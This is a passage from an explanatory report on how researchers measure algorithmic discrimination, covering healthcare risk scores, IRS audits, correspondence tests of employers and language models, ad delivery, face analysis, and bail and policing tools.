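Overclaimed credits are only part of unpaid tax, and a system designed to find overclaimed credits will not select the same people as one designed to find unpaid tax. The best-known example of such a mismatch comes from healthcare. US health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as more time with nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the extra help.

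Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had more uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against cost, the outcome label in the records, would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. A low predicted cost could mean that a patient was healthy or that a sick patient was not getting treatment.

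To estimate the effect on referrals, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. The Black share of referred patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People sometimes misread these figures as the share of Black patients who were referred, which would be far lower because the hospital automatically referred only 3% of all patients.

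The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients were, whereas a real tool has to predict it. The researchers therefore also trained new models on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This improvement was smaller than in the simulation, but it required no new information about patients.

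The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It and the researchers tested a label that combined health with cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores was 84% lower with this label. The test used existing records, so it does not show how many more Black patients got help or which version hospitals use now. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, published in 2021, Obermeyer and others advise health organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict, compare it with what their software actually predicts, and check whether the difference varies by group.

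The number of chronic conditions is a better label for need than cost is, but it may undercount illness in groups with poor access to care, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. Arrests have a similar weakness as a measure of crime in the COMPAS dispute.

A label can also be wrong because of how an organisation records it. The IRS judges its selection software partly by how often an audit leads to a change in the tax owed. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS counted an audit as leading to a change even if the taxpayer had simply not replied. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply.

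Suppose the IRS audits 100 people from each of two groups and finds nothing wrong with 20 in each. In group A, 70 people made errors and 10 did not reply. In group B, 45 made errors and 35 did not reply. The recorded success rate is 80% for both groups because non-replies count as successes, but among people who replied it is 78% for A and 69% for B. The IRS uses past results to plan future audits, so it could end up choosing the kinds of people who don't answer letters. GAO recommended also calculating the rate without non-replies. Excluding them could bias the rate too, because some people may not reply because they know their claim was wrong. In January 2025 the IRS said it planned to report the rate both ways that June.

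### No outcome for people who were refused

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 members of group B apply, the lender accepts 60, and 54 of them repay. The other 40 might all have repaid, or none of them might have, so the group's base rate of repayment could be from 54% to 94%. The false negative rate, here the share of reliable borrowers whom the lender refused, could be from zero to 43%. More records of accepted borrowers would not narrow these ranges.

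The most direct solution is to make some decisions at random. The IRS chooses returns at random for its research audits, which is why Elzayn and colleagues could estimate what audits of other returns would have found. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the losses. It could also check whether people it refused repaid loans from other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and the lender would learn nothing about people whom every lender refused.

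Another solution uses differences between decision-makers. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull applied it to bail decisions in New York City, where courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw defendants of about equal average risk, but some judges released many more of them than others did. The invented figures below show how this helps. In them, misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again.

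| Defendants released | Released and then committed misconduct, as a share of all defendants |
|---|---|
| 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% (projected) | 26% |

No judge releases everyone, but continuing the pattern suggests that 26% of defendants would commit misconduct if a judge did. The judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants therefore released 18 of the 26 who would commit misconduct (69%) and 62 of the 74 who would not (84%). Researchers can repeat this calculation for each race to compare release rates among people who would behave the same way.

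In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants remained after this comparison. Their *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) applied the method to a model they had trained without using race. The model recommended releasing White defendants about eight percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The cases date from 2008 to 2013, and no court used the model.

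The method depends on defendants being assigned to judges close to randomly and on the pattern continuing beyond the most lenient judge. It is more reliable if that judge releases 95% of defendants than if the judge releases 70%. It is also hard to apply to a lender whose software uses one cut-off for everybody, because there are no lenient and strict decision-makers to compare.

### Why success rates can mislead

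An older method, the outcome test, seems to avoid the problem by looking only at people who were accepted. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if a lender holds group B to a higher standard, B borrowers should repay more often than A borrowers. The test can give the wrong answer when the groups contain different mixes of safe and risky borrowers.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to a lender that knows each person's chance of repaying.

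| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 200 |
| 80% | 0 | 300 |
| 75% | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 300 | 300 |

If the lender accepts everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, it accepts 700 people from each group. About 625 of the A borrowers (89%) and about 580 of the B borrowers (83%) repay. The outcome test suggests that the lender applied a lower standard to group B, although it applied the same standard to everyone. The repayment rates differ because more of the accepted A borrowers were very likely to repay.

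Now suppose the lender requires a 78% chance of repayment from group B but still only 70% from group A. It turns down 200 people from B who are exactly as safe as 200 people it accepts from A. Of the 500 B borrowers it accepts, about 430 (86%) repay. That is still below group A's 89%, so the test again suggests favouritism towards B, even though the lender is discriminating against B.

The useful comparison is between the riskiest borrowers the lender accepts from each group. Under the single standard, these borrowers have a 75% chance of repaying in both groups. Under the unequal standards, the chance is 75% for A and 80% for B, which reveals the discrimination. A researcher with the lender's scores can look at borrowers just above the cut-off, as long as the scores mean the same thing in both groups.

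Without scores, differences between decision-makers can help again. In the bail example, a judge who releases 80% of defendants instead of 70% releases ten more people per 100, and four more commit misconduct. If the more lenient judge releases everyone the stricter one would, those ten people have an average risk of 40%. If the same calculation gave 20% for another group, judges would be detaining its members at a much lower level of risk.

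## Testing a system from outside

Researchers can avoid the problems of missing group data and unreliable outcome labels by inventing the applicants. They decide which group each applicant appears to belong to and can make the qualifications equal. They don't need the company's records, and often don't need its cooperation.

### Fictitious applications to real employers

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest correspondence test of US employers. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the researchers sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large firms. They aimed to apply for 125 jobs at each firm, every one in a different county, so that one prejudiced local manager could not account for a firm's whole result. Each job received up to four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively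 Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. The researchers assigned schools, past employers and other details at random so that these would balance out across thousands of applications.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But that rule is designed for real applicants, who may differ in relevant ways. Here the names were the only systematic difference, so even a small gap is evidence that some employers treated applicants differently because of the race they inferred from the names.

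The gap was concentrated in a minority of firms. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), they named 97 of the firms and gave them grades, which are not legal findings. The average gap was 24% at the two firms with the worst grade and 3% at firms with the best.

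Men and women had nearly equal contact rates overall, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A test that pooled all the employers would have missed this.

These results are a baseline for human and automated hiring combined, because the researchers could see whether an employer got in touch but not whether a person or a program had rejected an applicant. The racial gap was similar across the vendors that ran firms' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. Software could still have contributed a similar gap at every firm. When an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers filled in answers that would pass, so they could not have detected a disparity like the one in pymetrics's games.

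### Buying job advertisements

Some people never apply because they never see the job advertised. Researchers can study this by posing as users or as advertisers. In 2015 Datta and colleagues created simulated users whose Google settings differed only in gender. Google showed a coaching agency's ads promising high salaries to the simulated men more often than to the simulated women. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that this experiment could not determine whether the agency had chosen to target men or the platform had selected them itself.

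An advertiser knows what audience it requested, so it can rule out its own targeting as the reason two ads reached different people. In 2019 Ali and colleagues bought ads on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% men, while their ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was about 85% women.

Two mechanisms can produce such a gap without any targeting by the advertiser. The platform may show the ad to the people it predicts will click on it, or one group may cost more to reach. If showing an ad to a woman costs twice as much as showing it to a man, a platform trying to get the most views from a small budget will show it mostly to men. To examine the platform's predictions, Ali and colleagues used images so transparent that people could not see them. The images still changed who received the ads, so Facebook's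 software must have been analysing the pictures and not just learning from viewers' reactions.

A platform could object that fewer women are qualified for lumber jobs or want them. Imana and colleagues (2021) addressed the first part of this objection by buying ads for pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications, one at a company that employed mostly men and the other at a company with a larger share of women. Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender even within these pairs, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as evidence that a platform can reproduce occupational gender gaps whatever audience the advertiser chooses.

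Regulators have since acted on ad delivery. In June 2022 the US Justice Department settled a housing ad case against Meta, Facebook's owner, for a civil penalty of $115,054. According to Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the department described the case as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose opinions are not binding, found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by gender, after the campaign group Global Witness had tested job ads in the country.

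Unlike most tests with invented cases, these experiments measure what a deployed system does to real people, but they record only who saw the ad. A woman who never saw it may have found the job elsewhere, and the researchers cannot tell how many of the men who saw it applied. Platforms also change their delivery systems often, so the 2019 and 2021 figures are historical.

### Testing face analysis on labelled photographs

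Researchers usually test face analysis software on photographs for which they know the right answer. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial tools, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classified faces as male or female. The tools did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 20.8% to 34.7% of them. Error rates were 11.8 to 19.2 percentage points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones, and 8.1 to 20.6 points higher for women than for men.

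The design measures a difference in errors but does not identify its cause. A common explanation was that the companies had trained their software on too few dark-skinned faces. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a follow-up, also from 2018, in which Muthukumar and colleagues examined other gender classifiers in a laboratory and argued against this explanation. Many collections of training photographs include many celebrities, and female celebrities tend to wear more noticeable make-up than other women. The classifiers had apparently learned to treat make-up as a sign that a face was a woman's.

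All three companies worked to reduce the disparities. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier, so the 2018 error rates are not evidence about tools in use today.

Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from face recognition, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one comparisons, many of the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. If an algorithm made one false match in 100,000 comparisons of white faces, a hundredfold difference would mean one in 1,000 for Asian or African American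 faces.

The size of the disparity depended heavily on the algorithm, and some algorithms from developers in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces. NIST has tested many newer algorithms since 2019, so its early ratios should not be quoted as current error rates. Even a current rate would only partly predict how often police identify the wrong person, which also depends on the quality of the images, the threshold for a match and whether an officer looks for other evidence.

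### Changing the name on a résumé that a language model reads

Employers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read applications. A researcher can give a model the same résumé under two names and compare its answers. This costs far less than applying for real jobs. Dozens of teams have done it, with conflicting results.

Early studies often reported bias against Black applicants, particularly men. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (October 2024) described significant racial and gender bias in how three models ranked résumés. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o score about 361,000 résumés. The models scored women higher than men with the same qualifications but gave Black men lower scores. By contrast,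 in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of the large employer experiment. They showed 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced just one candidate in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443. Across all pairs, this is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, coincidentally the same as among the real employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names.

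For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models available that year. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate applications, make yes-or-no decisions and rank candidates. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a consistent gap in favour of men in a different output, estimated salary. They had five models estimate a suitable salary for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior human-resources expert.

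| Study | Models | Output | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Several, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Résumé score | Women higher, Black men lower |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Several language models | Assessment of candidates | Slightly favours women and non-White candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes or no to a phone interview | Favours White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 |
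| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Yes or no to a phone interview | No gap, or favours Black names by up to 3.0 points; mostly favours women, by up to 5.8 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models available in 2026 | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No significant gap after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Salary estimate | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher; race results less consistent |

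### Why the results disagree

Differences between the models are part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to correct bias after the main stage of training first pushed models towards favouring minority names and then towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. Their gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and was undetectable in 2026. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect this later training, but neither team tested the idea. The earlier generation consists of a single model, which weakens the claim of a reversal between generations. Two Llama models from 2024 also differed considerably, with the smaller favouring Black names by 3.0 points and the larger showing no significant gap.

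A recent study can also use old models. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026, but their models include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old.

Differences between models can't explain all the conflicting results. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, among other models, favoured women when scoring résumés, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men when choosing whom to interview. The tasks, résumés and prompts all differed. Estimating a salary is even less like making a hiring decision. A model that has learned that men tend to earn more could predict a higher salary for a man and still be more likely to recommend a woman for interview.

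Studies also differ in how they signal an applicant's gender. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, and also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then tested the two kinds of signal separately on a sample of 300 résumés with four of the models. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where that second effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so much of the apparent response to gender came from the adjectives. Real reference letters tend to describe women and men differently, so the combined gap could still matter in practice, but it isn't comparable with a result from changing a name alone.

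The decision rule can turn a tiny difference into a large one or remove it. Suppose a model always scores a résumé at 70 with one name and 69 with another. An employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 70 will interview only the applicant with the first name, but with a cut-off of 60 both get interviews. In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction. When the same models made yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded a gap as large as the 2.1 points found among real employers.

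Small details of a test, such as the order in which candidates are listed, can affect the results as much as the names do. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same format, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If a test always listed White names first, its results would mix the effect of order with the effect of race.

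Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In one part of their experiment, they reworded the instructions, and Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points. But the Black and White names in that sample were attached to different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

Tests also need to be realistic, because models may detect that they are being tested when several applications differ only in the name. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models gave every such set a tie. When later asked to describe the request's purpose in their own words, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also gave a tie to every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. A tie may therefore be the sensible answer to otherwise identical applications, and it doesn't show that a model had a hidden preference.

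To get more natural rankings, the researchers mixed candidates of different quality. The models then identified the task as a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time. A multiple-choice question raised the figure to 70%, but the figure was 74% for comparable sets with no demographic contrast, so the question itself was evidently suggesting the answer.

More realistic prompts do not always make a model more neutral. Keita and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, after adding realistic context to their prompts. Simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked. However, Gaebler and colleagues found much the same pattern across several versions of their experiment, so not every result changes with the experiment's design.

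In these studies, the tests closest to the intended use deserve the most weight when choosing a hiring model. Good evidence shows that names can change a language model's hiring decisions, but the recent results do not support a general claim that such models favour White applicants.

### What a name signals besides race

A reader may infer someone's education, income or citizenship, as well as their race, from their name. Kline, Rose and Walters checked whether employers reacted to differences among names associated with the same race and sex. They detected no effect of the individual first name, which suggests that employers were responding mainly to race and sex. But the check would not reveal an assumption that employers made about all applicants with distinctively Black names, such as that they came from poorer families.

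An employer who presumes that applicants are poor because their names sound Black is still treating them differently because of their names. Whether employers are reacting to race itself or to something they infer from it matters more for choosing a remedy. If they were reacting to presumed poverty, for instance, evidence of a good school might reduce the gap.

Language models process text in fragments, and an unusual name may take more fragments than a common one. People would hardly notice this difference, but Keita and colleagues cite research in which it changed models' results. An apparent racial effect could therefore be due partly to how rare a name is in the training text.

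Researchers can signal an applicant's race more strongly by adding information, but that information may also affect decisions for reasons other than race. Keita and colleagues added memberships and, for some groups, a language. In a check, four models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The clause for White applicants mentioned an alumni network and volunteer mentoring, either of which an employer might value, so the team could not attribute differences between racial groups to race alone.

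There is also a more basic disagreement about what it would mean to vary only race. In 1995 Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman published an experiment in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers wore similar clothes, drove similar rental cars and memorised the same answers. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men. But the researchers did not try to remove differences in accent.

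*Testing discrimination in practice* defends that choice by arguing that accent may be part of what people understand race to be. If a dealer charges a Black customer more because of the way he speaks, a test that holds accent constant would miss some of the discrimination. Dress and behaviour raise the same problem. On this view, no version of the experiment isolates race itself, but each can show whether people respond to a particular set of signals. A test that changes only a name will probably underestimate how much discrimination people face in everyday life.

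### From a laboratory prompt to an employer's product

The language-model studies test general-purpose models with prompts the researchers wrote. An employer's product may behave differently even if it uses one of the same models. Its vendor might remove names before passing the résumé to the model, add a detailed job description, or combine the model's score with answers to other questions. The employer then chooses a cut-off score, and a recruiter may overrule the software.

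Gao and colleagues cite the lawsuit against Workday as a reason for their research but did not test Workday's product. Their prompt gave the company, job title, location and date of each vacancy, but no description of the work. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 base profiles for each type of decision and state that their results do not certify any deployed system as fair or unfair.

Testing a model by changing names could overstate or understate the bias of a product built on it. A product that conceals names might have none of the bias that researchers found in the underlying model. But a model with no name bias could still disadvantage a group through details that differ among real applicants, such as career breaks. The position-level gaps in pymetrics's recommendations arose from gameplay, without any names to change.

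Researchers can get closer to actual use by applying through employers' own websites, as Kline, Rose and Walters did. They then test the whole process, including the vendor's settings and the recruiter's judgement, but cannot tell which step caused a gap. Testing the vendor's software directly would help to locate the cause, if the vendor allowed it. Neither approach replaces a field experiment with real applicants, which can measure what happens to people when an organisation adopts a tool.

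### What a controlled test can establish

Controlled tests isolate cause much better than records do. Researchers who assign the names themselves know that changing the names caused the average difference in the results, whereas an analyst working from records can adjust only for the differences that someone recorded.

Kim and Eisler argue that this makes algorithms easier to examine than people. A human recruiter's decision may depend on mood, fatigue and the order of the applications, and nobody can make the recruiter decide again as if the first decision had never happened. Researchers can run software on the same application repeatedly, change one detail and measure the effect. They can also remove an input or substitute another model and see whether the disparity shrinks. They can do all this without understanding the software's internal calculations.

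This is a strong argument for testing software that researchers can access repeatedly in a fixed version. But Kim and Eisler go too far when they describe algorithms as always consistent. They acknowledge that a language model can give different answers to the same request, but argue that its overall pattern remains stable. That pattern can still change when the vendor updates the model, and the experiments with language models show how much it can depend on the prompt and the format of the decision. An employer would need to test the exact setup it uses, and retest it after a change.

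Their argument is also stronger for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. A researcher can use invented résumés alone to test whether a name changes a decision. To measure disparate impact, the researcher also needs to know how relevant characteristics are distributed among real applicants. For example, software that penalises career breaks will select fewer women in the test only if the researcher gives the invented women more breaks than the invented men, and the researcher needs information about real applicants to know whether that difference is realistic.

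## Whether using an algorithm widens or narrows disparities

To find out what changed when an organisation adopted a hiring tool, a researcher has to compare outcomes under the new system, including how staff use the tool's recommendations, with outcomes under the old process. A gap between groups in the recommendations does not show whether the tool did better or worse than the recruiters it replaced, and neither does a test with invented résumés.

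### The comparison

For two groups, A and B, the effect on the gap is:

(A's rate with the system − B's rate with it) − (A's rate without it − B's rate without it)

Suppose judges release 30% of both group A and group B before they receive risk scores, and 50% of A and 40% of B afterwards. The gap has widened from zero to 10 percentage points, even though a larger share of group B is released than before. Whether a disparity widens or narrows can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a tool raises A's selection rate from 20% to 40% and B's from 10% to 25%, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, but the impact ratio (B's rate divided by A's) improves from 0.50 to 0.63.

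People often compare the old process with a hypothetical one in which staff follow the software's advice exactly. Anyone with the scores can calculate the results of that hypothetical process. But staff often ignore the advice, so the calculated results can differ greatly from what happened.

The researcher also has to choose which outcome to measure. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias measure departures from the decision-maker's goal, such as profit. In his example, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm predicts will be most profitable, and it passes over two Black employees because they are likely to have caring responsibilities. An economist finds no bias because the algorithm is maximising profit. Kasy would have researchers estimate how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within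 them. Welfare is closer to what most people care about, but it is harder to measure than promotions, and someone must decide how much weight to give the worse off.

The most reliable design is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which cases come with the software's advice. They don't need to manipulate anyone's apparent race, as they would in a correspondence test, because they use race only to sort the results. The main danger is that an official who sees scores in half the cases may start to apply what they have learned to the other half, which would make the software's effect look smaller than it is.

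Without a trial, researchers can estimate an algorithm's effect from staggered adoption or a change in policy. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns of two problems with these designs. A change at one organisation can affect others, for instance if applicants who dislike an employer's new software apply to its competitors instead. Chance events can also have effects that last for years, so a long run of monthly figures from a few adopters is weaker evidence than it appears.

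Few sectors have studies of either kind. The table lists the main examples, including two that lack a full comparison with the earlier process.

| Setting | Compared with | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky, 2011–2013 | The same scores without recommendations | Racial gap widened, mostly because judges differed in following the advice |
| Bail in Dane County, 2017–2019 | Randomly chosen hearings without scores | No detected change by race |
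| Police patrols in Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Patrols planned by crime analysts | No detected change in the racial mix of arrests |
| Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, from 2016 | Earlier practice, and the software alone | Narrower than before, but the software alone would have had a wider gap than workers did |
| US mortgages, 2009–2019 | Other lenders | Similar for some loans, narrower for others |
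| US pandemic business loans | The same banks before automation | Lending to Black-owned firms rose |
| Welfare applications in Amsterdam, 2023 | The model's results in development | Bias returned, against different groups |
| Technology jobs | Evaluators without AI scores | Gap between women and men closed |

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* Judges initially heard only whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone who scored below 14, the cut-off for high risk.

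Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. She studied about 142,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, comparing the change in bail decisions for people below the cut-off with the change for people above it, who got no recommendation. The recommendation made low- and moderate-risk defendants 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

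She also compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. After the law took effect, those just below were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. A gap of 6.1 points had existed before the law, partly because judges were already told that people below the cut-off were moderate risk and those above it were high risk. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 points as the effect of the recommendation.

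The advice raised white defendants' chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points and Black defendants' chance by 9.4 points. The difference is about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

Before the law, 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants avoided money bail, a gap of 1.4 points. Afterwards the gap was 9.3 points. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case and required money bail from everyone else, the gap would still have widened, to 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Most of the actual increase came from judges' departures from the recommendations.

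When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the recommendations, the racial difference in their effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference therefore came from variation between judges, rather than from individual judges following the advice more often for white defendants. Suppose a judge in a nearly all-white county follows the advice in 80% of cases and a judge in a more mixed county follows it in 50%, both regardless of the defendant's race. Black defendants across the state will benefit less because they are more likely to appear before the second judge. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives elected judges political cover if a released defendant commits a crime, and that they may feel less protected in racially mixed counties. Her data are consistent with that explanation but don't test it directly.

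Fewer people left jail than one might infer from these figures. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. Some people who must pay bail can afford it and are released, so a change in bail decisions may not change releases by the same amount. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that even the initial effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Kentucky replaced this scoring tool with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013.

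### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before committing to it. The PSA uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the scores and recommendation to the official at a first hearing if the case number was even and withheld them if it was odd. The official then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return.

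*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. But missed court dates, new crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. For example, new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it.

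Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so better bail decisions could not have prevented much misconduct.

A study with a small sample can also find "no significant change" when there is a real effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports counts for the trial's first 1,891 cases, which allow a rough check.

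| Received cash bail | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 28.7% (105 of 366) | 29.9% (110 of 368) |
| White men | 24.1% (92 of 381) | 26.6% (100 of 376) |
| Racial gap among men | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |
| All men | 26.4% (197 of 747) | 28.2% (210 of 744) |
| All women | 20.9% (41 of 196) | 16.2% (33 of 204) |
| Gap between men and women | 5.5 points | 12.0 points |

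The racial gap among men narrowed by 1.2 points, but the 95% margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 10 points to a widening of about 8. These early data are compatible with no effect on the racial gap, and an effect as large as Kentucky's falls just outside that range. The full trial had more cases, so its estimate should be more precise.

In the same counts, the gap between men and women widened by 6.6 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. When Imai and colleagues used a statistical model to compare men and women at the same level of risk, they found a significant widening in some comparisons, mainly those concerning new violent crime. That finding is fragile because only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent crime, and few of the defendants were women.

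Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the early data to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Selective labels make this difficult, since nobody knows how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation gets round this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains the same unknown number of people who would miss court on a signature bond. If 170 people with signature bonds miss court in the half without scores and 150 in the half with them, then officials who saw the scores must have set cash bail for 20 more such people. The study found no significant improvement from the PSA on this kind of comparison.

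When the official in Dane County did not see the PSA's recommendation, the decision differed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The recommendations were harsher than the official's decisions, and following them every time in the half of cases decided without the PSA would have raised the share of people given cash bail from 25% to 37%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this would have imposed bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Discretion weakened the effect of the advice, as it had in Kentucky, but in Dane County it spared many defendants from cash bail.

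The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes the PSA as a tool that officials may still use.

### A simulated feedback loop and a field trial in policing

Critics of predictive policing argue that the software sends officers back to places they already patrol heavily. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols have left 60 recorded crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each night the software sends one patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol finds one crime. After 100 nights the first district has 160 recorded crimes and the second still has 40. The first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%, although the two districts still have equal crime.

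If residents of each district also report one crime a night, the totals after 100 nights are 260 and 140, and the first district's share is 65%. The loop is weaker because some of the data no longer depends on where officers go. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved mathematically why such loops occur when a system learns from crimes that patrols discover. In their model, police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

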